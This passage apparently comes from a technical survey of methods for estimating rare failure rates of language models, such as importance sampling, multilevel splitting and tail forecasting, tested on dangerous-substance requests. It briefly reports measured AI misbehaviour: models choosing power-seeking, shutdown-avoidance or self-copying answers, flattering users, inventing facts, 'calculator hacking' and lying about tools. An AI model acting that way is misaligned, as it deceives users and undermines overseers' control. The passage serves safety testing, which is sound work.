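A language model may also refuse to paraphrase the most dangerous requests. Grok-3 refused four of the 313 requests that Angell and colleagues gave it, and all four related to biological hazards. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by using translation software for most of their rewordings, since it translates harmful text like any other text.

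For longer conversations, testers sometimes use a language model to play the user. Several recent comparisons found that these simulated users differ from real ones:

- In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), they used polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people.
- *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, which made the AI agents under test look more successful than they were with people.
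- *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) had a language model reconstruct 998 real WildChat messages. A judge gave the real messages an average score of 4.07 for sounding like a user, and the reconstructions 2.94.
- *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, and tried to narrow it by combining simulators with different strengths.

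These comparisons show that a tester can't treat simulated messages as a random sample of real ones. None of them measured rare harmful outputs, so we can't tell from them whether simulated users would make a bound too high or too low.

If a tester knows how the two differ, reweighting can correct part of the error. Suppose 30,000 machine-written prompts produce no failures, but only 600 of them contain typos. The 95% bound is 0.5% for prompts with typos and about 0.01% for the rest. If 30% of real prompts contain typos, the bound for real use is

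0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 0.01% = 0.157%.

This is about 16 times the 0.01% the tester would get by ignoring the difference. The combined bound holds with at least 90% confidence, but it corrects only for typos. A tester can't reweight a kind of wording that the test left out.

Testers can collect more natural wordings by describing a situation to volunteers and asking each to write one prompt, without showing them an example. Machine-written paraphrases are still an easy way to look for dangerous wordings. If the model fails 19% of the time on one of them, testers can search real conversations to find out how common similar prompts are.

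## Can very small probabilities be estimated with fewer trials?

Fewer trials are sometimes enough if the tester can make failures more common in a controlled way. A few hundred outputs may then be enough to estimate a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, which would otherwise take about a million. But the estimate covers only the kinds of failure that appear in those outputs, so it can be far too low, and it is not an upper confidence bound.

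### What direct sampling costs

Measuring a failure probability takes more trials than ruling it out. The number of failures in n trials averages n × p and typically varies by about √(n × p), so the relative standard error of the observed rate is about

1/√(n × p).

An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the system fails once in 10,000 uses, collecting them takes a million trials.

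| Failure probability | Clean trials to exclude it at 95% | Trials to measure it with a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling collects failures faster by drawing outputs from a proposal distribution in which they are common. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and Q(x) the probability of x under the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability is then

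p = Σ P(x) × h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand sum is an average over draws from the proposal, so the tester can estimate it by drawing n outputs from the proposal, adding up the weights P(x)/Q(x) of the failures, and dividing by n. If the proposal can produce every failing output that the original model can, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions equals p.

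Suppose a model should refuse a certain request but answers it openly once in 10,000 outputs. The tester alters the model to answer openly half the time by making every open answer 5,000 times as likely. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 draws are failures, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000. The number of failures typically varies by about 11, so the relative error is about 4.5%. Direct sampling would need 5 million outputs to be as accurate.

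Real weights vary, which makes the estimate less accurate. If their standard deviation were three times their mean, the error from 500 draws would be about 19%.

The ideal proposal would draw only failing outputs, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give p exactly. Building this proposal would require already knowing p, so testers have to approximate the proposal.

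### How an unbiased estimate can be four times too low

Suppose the model can also fail in another way. Three times in 10,000, it declines the request and then tells a story that contains the same instructions. The total failure probability is then 4 in 10,000. The alteration happens to suppress these stories, so the altered model tells one in only 1 of every 10 million outputs.

A sample of 500 has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing a story. If it contains none, the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, a quarter of the true value. The 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.1 in 10,000, so the tester cannot tell from the results that the estimate is too low.

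If a story does turn up, its weight is 0.0003/0.0000001, or 3,000. It adds 3,000/500 = 6 to the estimate, giving an impossible failure probability of 600%. This happens in about one in 20,000 samples, so stories add an average of 6/20,000 to the estimate, which equals their true probability of 0.0003. The method is therefore unbiased, but that doesn't help a tester who has only one sample.

This estimate is too low in 99.995% of tests, so it can't serve as a 95% upper confidence bound.

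To get a valid bound, the tester has to limit how strongly the proposal can suppress a failure. Suppose every failing output is at least r times as likely under the proposal as under the original model. If n draws contain no failures other than open answers, the 95% upper bound on the probability of all other failures is

3/(r × n).

In the example, r is 1/3,000 and the formula gives 18, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. *Defensive sampling* partly fixes this by taking some of the draws from the original model. If each draw is equally likely to come from either model, r is at least 1/2, and 500 draws bound the probability of the other failures at 1.2%. About 250 direct trials would give the same bound.

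A large r would give a much tighter bound than direct sampling. If every failure were at least 1,000 times as likely under the proposal distribution (r = 1,000), 30,000 draws with no failures would bound the failure probability at 1 in 10 million. But the tester would have to show that this minimum ratio holds even for failures nobody has seen.

### Sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues used a copy of the tested model as their proposal, with its internal activations altered to make harmful outputs more common. They could adjust the strength of the alteration, blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and switch to the original model after a set number of tokens.

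A stronger alteration produces more harmful outputs, but it isn't always better, because many of those outputs are so unlikely under the original model that their weights are close to zero.

Switching back to the original model early keeps the weights from varying too much. An output's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and the ratio is exactly 1 for every token that the original model writes. Suppose the ratios for the altered model's tokens typically differ from 1 by 5%, independently of each other. If the altered model writes 100 tokens, 500 weighted draws are about as informative as 390 equally weighted ones. If it writes a 9,000-token chain of thought, billions of weighted draws would be needed to match a single equally weighted one. Angell and colleagues propose extending the method to reasoning models, which would require overcoming this problem.

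They chose the settings with the *cross-entropy method*, which uses the failures found so far to improve the proposal. They generated outputs with randomly chosen settings, weighted the harmful ones by how likely the original model was to write them, and picked the settings that made these weighted outputs most probable. They chose the settings using a tenth of the 313 harmful requests and used the same settings for all 313.

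With 1,000 draws per request, most estimates agreed well with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and that 500 draws are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The direct samples are a weak check on estimates at that level. At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average, which gives a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also left out requests with no failures in the direct samples (73% of requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B), so much smaller estimates were not checked directly.

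The method also worked for failures on harmless prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 prompts for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behavior.

Blending in the original model's probabilities lets the proposal produce every output, but gives only limited protection against missed failures. Suppose the blend is half and half, and the switch comes after five tokens. Each of the five ratios is at most 2, so no weight can exceed 2^5 = 32, and r is at least 1/32. After 500 draws, the bound on any kind of failure that didn't appear would be 19%, compared with 0.6% from 500 direct samples. Without the switch, a weight could reach about 10^30 after 100 tokens.

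Importance sampling doesn't reduce the effect of false alarms either. In the example with open answers, the altered model still refuses half the time, and each refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 draws, the estimate rises by 2/500, or 0.4%, which is 40 times the true probability of an open answer. People should therefore check the flagged outputs, starting with those with the largest weights.

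This method requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own models, but outsiders can't use it on most commercial ones. Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version might need only the ability to supply the start of an answer and read the token probabilities.

### Learning which inputs fail

Testers without access to a model's weights can change its inputs instead. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine templates for school arithmetic problems. Each template had blanks for names and numbers and gave roughly 100,000 problems. One describes a juggler with a certain number of balls, some fraction of which are golf balls, and some fraction of those golf balls are blue. Because the researchers chose the distribution of problems, they could calculate the importance weights exactly without seeing inside the model.

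Each trial consisted of asking one question several times and taking the most common answer. The trial failed if that answer was wrong or if there was a tie. The failure probabilities therefore describe a system with majority voting, not a single output.

The failures were highly concentrated. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on the juggling template occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, one of 31 possible values. In one example, the model had to work out 2/7 of 84 golf balls and answered 12 instead of 24.

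Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such inputs. The program

1. starts with every value of every blank equally likely;
2. draws a batch of problems and keeps those that the model fails;
3. weights each failure by P(x)/Q(x), and calculates how often each value appears among the weighted failures;
4. moves the probability of each value a tenth of the way toward that share;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds in total, and then blends in the original distribution as a defense against missed failures.

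If 2/7 accounts for 82% of the failures, its probability rises from 3% to 11% after one round and to about 55% after ten.

Even such a strong pattern saves only a limited amount of work, because the tester still has to measure the other 18% of failures, which are spread over the remaining 30 fractions. If the program used only this one blank, it would do best to draw 2/7 about 28% of the time, which would reduce the number of problems needed about threefold. Kim and colleagues report 2.4- to 5.4-fold savings for this template and model.

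Their largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with 16 votes per problem on a template about harvesting fruit. Nearly all its failures there involved multiplying 35 by 43, which appears in 1 of every 540 problems. With eight votes, the saving was only a factor of 2.8.

Voting makes the pattern clearer because it removes occasional errors. A majority vote of 16 outputs will almost never be wrong on a problem the model gets wrong 10% of the time, and will almost always be wrong on one it gets wrong 90% of the time. The method may therefore help less for a product that gives users a single sampled answer. Kim and colleagues also count each problem once regardless of the number of votes, even though the 16-vote test needs 16 outputs per problem.

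The 156-fold saving is exceptional. With one setting for how much of the original distribution to blend in, the median reported saving across 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes is about 2.8-fold, and only six combinations exceed 10-fold.

Several features of the experiment make the savings look better than a tester could expect in practice:

- Kim and colleagues generated between 16 and 40 outputs for each problem in advance and drew the votes from these stored outputs. This was a sensible way to test the method repeatedly, but it took far more outputs than the method itself would need.
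- They calculated each saving with the best batch and sample sizes, among those whose intervals contained the true value in 98% to 100% of repeated tests. A tester who doesn't know the true value can't select sizes this way.
- They left out nine of the 27 pairs of model and template because these showed too few failures, and those are the cases where a tester would most want help.

The excluded cases show that the program cannot update the distribution until a batch contains a failure. If a model fails on one problem in a million, a batch of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of containing a failure.

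"Five nines" in the paper's title means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, but the lowest non-zero failure probability in the results is about 17 in 100,000. At that level, the method could still distinguish between models that look equally good on ordinary benchmarks. On one template with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

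In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied much rarer events in much smaller models. The models had one, two or four layers and used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the input. Each input was a string of randomly drawn tokens, such as English words or hexadecimal digits. The rare event was that a particular token became the model's most probable next token.

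The researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how likely each output token was. For each model and type of input, they chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to usually produce the target token even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produced the target token. One raised the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could also find tokens that helped only in combination.

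The other two methods extrapolated from typical inputs, so the event did not have to occur in the sample. The simpler one recorded how far the target token's score was below the highest score, and fitted roughly a bell curve to these gaps. If the average gap is five standard deviations, a bell curve puts the probability of closing it at about 3 in 10 million. Such estimates are very sensitive to the standard deviation, because one 10% larger would make the probability almost ten times higher.

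The more elaborate method split the activations from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works well if the two parts vary independently, but it underestimates the probability if they tend to reach extreme values together. Multiplying the failure probabilities of separately written programs gives an underestimate for the same reason.

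The next table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared errors into typical factors by which the estimates were too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell-curve extrapolation | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Input search, separate positions | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Input search, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

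Input search did best, but its estimates were still typically off by a factor of four to seven. These figures understate the error a tester would see, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester wouldn't know.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching can be impractical even when the probability is easy to work out. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a seemingly random 256-bit string. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string, so a search would find nothing and give an estimate of zero, though 1 in 2^256 is a reasonable estimate.

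They also acknowledge that developers could filter out a single unwanted token. The failures that matter usually involve longer outputs, and the words in real prompts are not drawn independently.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. It requires a score that rises as an output gets closer to failure. If L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K are increasing thresholds, and reaching L_K counts as a failure, then

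p = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂ | reached L₁) × … × P(reach L_K | reached L_(K−1)).

Suppose a case must pass six successive thresholds to fail, and a tenth of the cases that get to each threshold pass it. The failure probability is then 0.1^6, or one in a million. A tester who could draw 1,000 independent cases at each threshold would estimate this probability with a relative error of about 23%, using 6,000 draws in total. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million draws for the same error.

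In practice, the program can't draw new cases above a threshold directly, so it discards the cases below the threshold and copies the ones above it. It then makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that moves a copy back below the threshold.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's small models and target tokens. Their splitting score was the gap between the model's score for the target token and its highest score for any other token. They changed the activations just before the model's output rather than the words, because activations can be changed in small steps. To keep the changed activations realistic, they used a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs.

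The result therefore depends on how well the fitted distribution describes very unusual activations. The program can also reach activations that no actual text would produce. On the hexadecimal inputs, some estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu traced to the fitted distribution.

The methods were scored without Wu and Hilton's adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found no triggering input and so estimated the probability as zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

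Which of the two activation methods looks better depends on the penalty for underestimating. Wu and Hilton's main measure of error is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1,

where p is the true probability and e the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Parulekar and Liu designed a family of measures with an adjustable penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero. At one setting, errors by the same factor in either direction count about equally.

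For example, suppose method A always overestimates by a factor of ten, while method B is exactly right half the time and underestimates by a factor of ten the other half. Lower scores are better.

| Penalty | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier for underestimates | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Equal in both directions | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The same reversal happened in the experiments. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting beat recombined activations in the one-layer and four-layer models and performed about as well in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, recombined activations did better because they tended to overestimate.

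Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release would usually prefer the overestimates. But overestimating most of the time on these tokens doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the probability of any other event. Parulekar and Liu say that their method estimates risk and doesn't certify safety.

Differences between methods on the rarest tokens are also uncertain. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate used as its true probability has a relative error of about 48%.

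### Rewriting outputs step by step

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied complete outputs. They had TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, add 100 tokens to the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. One rare event they looked for was text too difficult for a child, measured by a readability score based on word and sentence length.

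Their method is a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each text is a random modification of the one before. The program cuts the current story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new version scores higher, the program keeps it. If it scores lower, the program keeps it with probability

exp(b × (new score − old score)),

where b sets how strongly the chain favors difficult text. With b at 1, the program accepts a drop of one point 37% of the time. This rule applies when the new ending comes from the model itself and all outputs have the same length. The token probabilities then cancel out, so the tester needs only the scores and the ability to have the model continue a partial output.

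Over many steps, the chain produces difficult stories much more often than the model normally would. Dorman and colleagues ran chains with several values of b and combined the results, using importance weights to recover the original probabilities.

The main results required about a billion generated tokens, which is a lot for one opening and a small model, although large providers process far more every minute.

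A chain can get stuck among similar texts and miss other kinds of failure. To detect this, Dorman and colleagues compared separate chains and discarded the results for any value of b at which the chains disagreed too much. This check doesn't catch the problem if all the chains miss the same kind of failure.

Both the Markov chain and multilevel splitting rely on a score that shows progress toward failure. Readability changes gradually, but many safety judges return only "harmful" or "harmless". With such a judge, neither method has any guidance until a failure appears by chance. A model that fails only after one exact phrase would cause the same problem, because texts that nearly contain the phrase would look completely safe.

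### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | Access needed | Range tested | Models | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Outputs only | Any, if there are enough trials | Any | A valid upper confidence bound |
| Altered model, Angell and colleagues | Model weights | Checked to about 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 14 billion parameters | Unbiased, but can miss failures |
| Learned inputs, Kim and colleagues | Outputs, and inputs with adjustable parts | 17 in 100,000 and above | Two open models with 7 and 20 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unbiased, with approximate intervals |
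| Input search, Wu and Hilton | Model weights and exact input probabilities | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 4 layers | Unbiased in principle, but often returns zero |
| Recombined activations, Wu and Hilton | Internal activations | Same as above | 1 to 4 layers | None unless the parts are independent |
| Splitting, Parulekar and Liu | Internal activations | Same as above | 1 to 4 layers | None unless the fitted distribution is correct |
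| Markov chain, Dorman and colleagues | Ability to continue partial outputs, and a gradual score | Extreme readability scores and unusually likely or unlikely text | 8 million parameters | Correct in the long run, with no fixed deadline |

The experiments with the rarest events used the smallest models and the simplest definition of failure. None of these studies checked an estimate of 1 in a million for harmful text from a full-sized chat model. Nazeri and colleagues' tree search can prove that such a failure is possible, but it gives only a lower bound on its probability.

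A tester can report an estimate from one of these methods alongside a bound from direct sampling. Suppose 30,000 random trials produce no failures, and importance sampling on the same distribution of prompts gives an estimated probability of 2 in a million for open answers. The tester can report that open answers occur about twice in a million uses and that the total failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, with 95% confidence. The estimate doesn't lower the bound, because the other 98 in a million could be failures that the proposal never produces.

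Importance sampling is more useful for checking whether a change to the model reduced a known kind of failure. Suppose retraining lowers the probability of open answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Direct sampling would need several hundred thousand outputs from each version to detect the difference reliably. With a proposal as good as the one in the constructed example, 500 draws per version would be enough. The tester would have to build a new proposal for the retrained model and would still need direct trials to check for new kinds of failure.

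## Can tests predict failures across millions of uses?

Tests can predict such failures to some extent if the tester knows how likely each test prompt is to cause a failure, not just whether it did. The riskiest test prompts can then be used to estimate how risky the worst prompts will be in a much larger set. Researchers have made such forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. In their main experiment, more than a quarter of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were wrong by more than a factor of ten. Like importance sampling, this method gives estimates, not upper confidence bounds.

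### Why a few prompts can cause most failures

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes a model fail half the time, and every other prompt makes it fail once in a billion outputs. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of the bad ones. In 10 million uses, the bad prompts come up about 100 times and cause about 50 failures. All the other prompts together have about a 1% chance of causing a failure.

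Failures needn't be this concentrated. If every prompt had the same failure probability, more uses would bring more failures but no riskier prompts. But failure probabilities often differ enormously between prompts, as they did between the rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested. When they do, a larger sample of prompts will usually contain riskier ones.

An ordinary test hides these differences because a prompt that fails once in a billion outputs and one that fails once in 1,000 will both almost certainly pass a single trial. The method in *Forecasting* requires each prompt's failure probability, which shows how close the model came to failing.

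Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish three quantities that a developer might want to forecast for n prompts:

- the failure probability of the worst prompt;
- the share of prompts whose failure probability is above a threshold, such as 10%;
- the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n).

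The next table compares two hypothetical models on 100,000 prompts. Model A has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each prompt. Model B fails half the time on one prompt and never on the others.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 0.001% | 50% |
| Share of prompts above 10% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 50% |

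Model A is more likely to fail at least once, but nobody can make it fail reliably. An attacker who finds Model B's bad prompt can make it fail half the time.

### Fitting a line to the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast all three quantities from the ten riskiest prompts in a test. The tester

1. draws m prompts at random and estimates the failure probability p of each;
2. converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms;
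3. takes the ten highest scores and notes what share of the test prompts scored at least as high (with 1,000 prompts, this is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth);
4. fits a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b, through these ten points;
5. extends the line to smaller shares and converts the scores back into probabilities.

The score rises with p and can take any value, whereas p must be between 0 and 1. The score is −2.63 for a failure probability of one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000, and 0.37 for 50%.

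The reason for expecting a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families as the number of values grows. In the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a value x is

1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β),

and μ and β set the location and spread of the distribution. For large x, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the chance is then −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x.

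Nobody has proved that these scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as developers add computing power. They see drawing more prompts as a similar kind of search. Support for the assumption has to come mainly from how accurate the forecasts are.

To make a forecast, let Q be the score that only 1 in n prompts reaches. On the line,

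log(1/n) = a × Q + b.

Since log(1/n) is −log n, this gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The equation printed in the paper has −b in place of +b, which doesn't follow from the line before it.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts measures a failure probability of one in a million for the top 1 in 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the top 1 in 1,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give about 99% for the top 1 in 100, instead of the measured one in a million. The correct formula reproduces both measurements and gives the following forecasts.

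| Prompts | −log p | Failure probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The middle column shows a quicker calculation. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by the same factor, which is 1.5 here.

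If this line held for all prompts, the average failure probability would be about 1.3 in a million. More than 90% of the failures would come from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 prompts. The model would have a 12% chance of failing at least once in 100,000 uses, and would fail about 13 times in 10 million. An ordinary test with one output for each of 1,000 prompts would show no failures 99.9% of the time.

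### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts that tried to obtain the information. The researchers split these prompts into small test sets and large sets that stood in for real use, then checked whether results on the small sets predicted results on the large ones. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which hadn't yet been trained to act as assistants.

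They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the line, which is fitted to only the ten riskiest test prompts, with a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to −log p for all the test prompts. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Line through the ten riskiest | Log-normal fit |
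|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt | 1.7 (47-fold) | 2.4 (235-fold) |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 (6-fold) | 3.7 (4,500-fold) |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 (19-fold) | 2.5 (330-fold) |

The line did better every time, but its average error of 47-fold is still large, and individual errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that the line's forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average.

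Larger tests reduced the line's error much more than the log-normal fit's. When the test grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, the line's average error for the worst prompt fell from about 105-fold to 22-fold, while the log-normal fit's fell only from about 256-fold to 212-fold. This makes sense because the ten riskiest of 1,000 prompts are further out in the tail than the ten riskiest of 100. The log-normal fit depends mostly on typical prompts, and adding more of those gives little information about extreme ones.

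The line underestimated the risk of the worst prompt in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, but the expected share is higher. They forecast the risk level that 1 in n prompts exceeds, and even a perfect forecast of that level would be too low 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n random prompts exceeds it. The line's 34% share means that it tends to overestimate, which is the safer direction.

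A second experiment measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the undesirable answer to multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for the test, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The line's forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by about 14% on average, and those of the log-normal fit by about 32%. These probabilities were much larger than those in the first experiment, which leaves less room for error. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does when it can act.

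### What the line can miss

Ten is a small number of points, and the highest one depends heavily on luck. Even if every prompt followed the line in the constructed example exactly, in nine out of ten tests the riskiest of 1,000 random prompts would have a failure probability between about 1 in 70,000 and 1 in 235. The next table shows how the forecast changes if the riskiest prompt's failure probability is about a third as large or three times as large, while the failure probability at the top 1 in 100 stays at one in a million.

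| Riskiest of the 1,000 prompts | Forecast for the top 1 in 10,000 | Forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.03% | 0.9% | 6.1% |

A tenfold difference in one measurement changes the forecast more than twentyfold. Fitting ten points instead of two averages out some of this random variation, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the test. They suggest adding uncertainty estimates, which the method doesn't yet provide.

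Forecasting from the line also assumes that the riskiest prompts in real use are more extreme versions of the riskiest ones in the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. In that case, the line still gives a failure probability of 0.2% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts, although the true value is 100%.

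Another weakness is how the researchers measured failure. In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, p was the probability that the model would answer with one fixed sentence containing a key fact. A program can calculate this exactly without sampling, which made millions of measurements practical. But a model can give the same fact in many other words, so the total probability of a harmful answer may be far higher than p. For thresholds such as 10%, the researchers used the probability of a single keyword within the sentence, given the words before it. This probability is higher than that of the full sentence, but it applies only to an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer.

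The forecasts would still be useful if the prompts most likely to produce the fixed sentence were also the most likely to produce a harmful answer of any kind. To check this, Jones and colleagues sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. They used 10,000 prompts per substance, with 100 outputs each, or 500 if too few prompts had produced the keyword. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of about 3 for assuming that the worst prompt in use would be no worse than the worst in the test.

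This is encouraging, but it was an easier task. With 100 outputs per prompt, the smallest nonzero failure probability a tester can measure is 1%. The forecasts also covered at most 10,000 prompts. The check therefore provides little evidence on whether the line works for harmful answers that start out at one in a million. Sampling at that level would take a great deal of compute.

Importance sampling could reduce the amount of sampling needed, and Angell and colleagues propose replacing the fixed sentences with their own estimates. This would measure harmful answers more directly. But if the altered model missed a kind of failure on the riskiest prompts, the line would start too low and could understate the risk at every larger scale.

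Finally, Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the prompts standing in for real use from the same pool. In practice, users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their prompts once they learn what works. The researchers suggest updating the forecast with real prompts after release, which would make it less dependent on the original test. The updated forecast could warn of failures in a model already in use, but it would come too late to inform the decision to release it.

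### Forecasting without a line

Angell and colleagues used a simpler method to predict how risky the worst of n new prompts would be. Let F(t) be the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most t. If the new prompts come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of them exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n.

For example, if 1% of the test prompts have a failure probability above 10%, the chance that 100 new prompts include at least one such prompt is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

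They tried this on the 7,725 rewordings from their earlier experiment, using a random 30% as the test and the other 70% as unseen prompts. The formula predicted the worst of the unseen prompts well at several thresholds.

This trial was fairly easy. The larger group had only about 5,400 prompts, just over twice as many as the test. The random split also put rewordings of the same requests in both groups. Each request had 25 rewordings, so the chance that all of them ended up in the larger group was about 1 in 7,500. Almost every "unseen" prompt was a new wording of a request that the test already contained. The researchers would have to keep all the rewordings of a request in the same group to find out whether the method works for new requests.

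The formula also can't predict a failure rate higher than the highest one in the test. If the riskiest test prompt fails 30% of the time, F(0.3) is 1, so the formula would put the chance of meeting a prompt above 30% at 1 − 1^n = 0, even in a billion uses. For a threshold just below 30%, which one of the roughly 2,300 test prompts exceeds, it would give a 90% chance of meeting at least one prompt above the threshold among 5,400 new ones.

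The drop from 90% to zero comes from the size of the test. If none of 2,300 independent prompts is above 30%, the rule of three shows only that such prompts make up less than 0.13% of the total. If they made up 0.13%, 5,400 new prompts would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one. A tester who wants to bound the risk from prompts worse than any in the test has to either accept a bound this weak or assume a shape for the tail, as Jones and colleagues do.

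### Forecasts compared with real use

The best way to test a forecast is to release the model and count its failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* did this for forecasts from the replayed conversations described earlier, using about 700,000 real conversations for GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 for each of three earlier models. The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026 and revised them on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

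The forecasts were fairly close for most kinds of undesirable behavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big. The next table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

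| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
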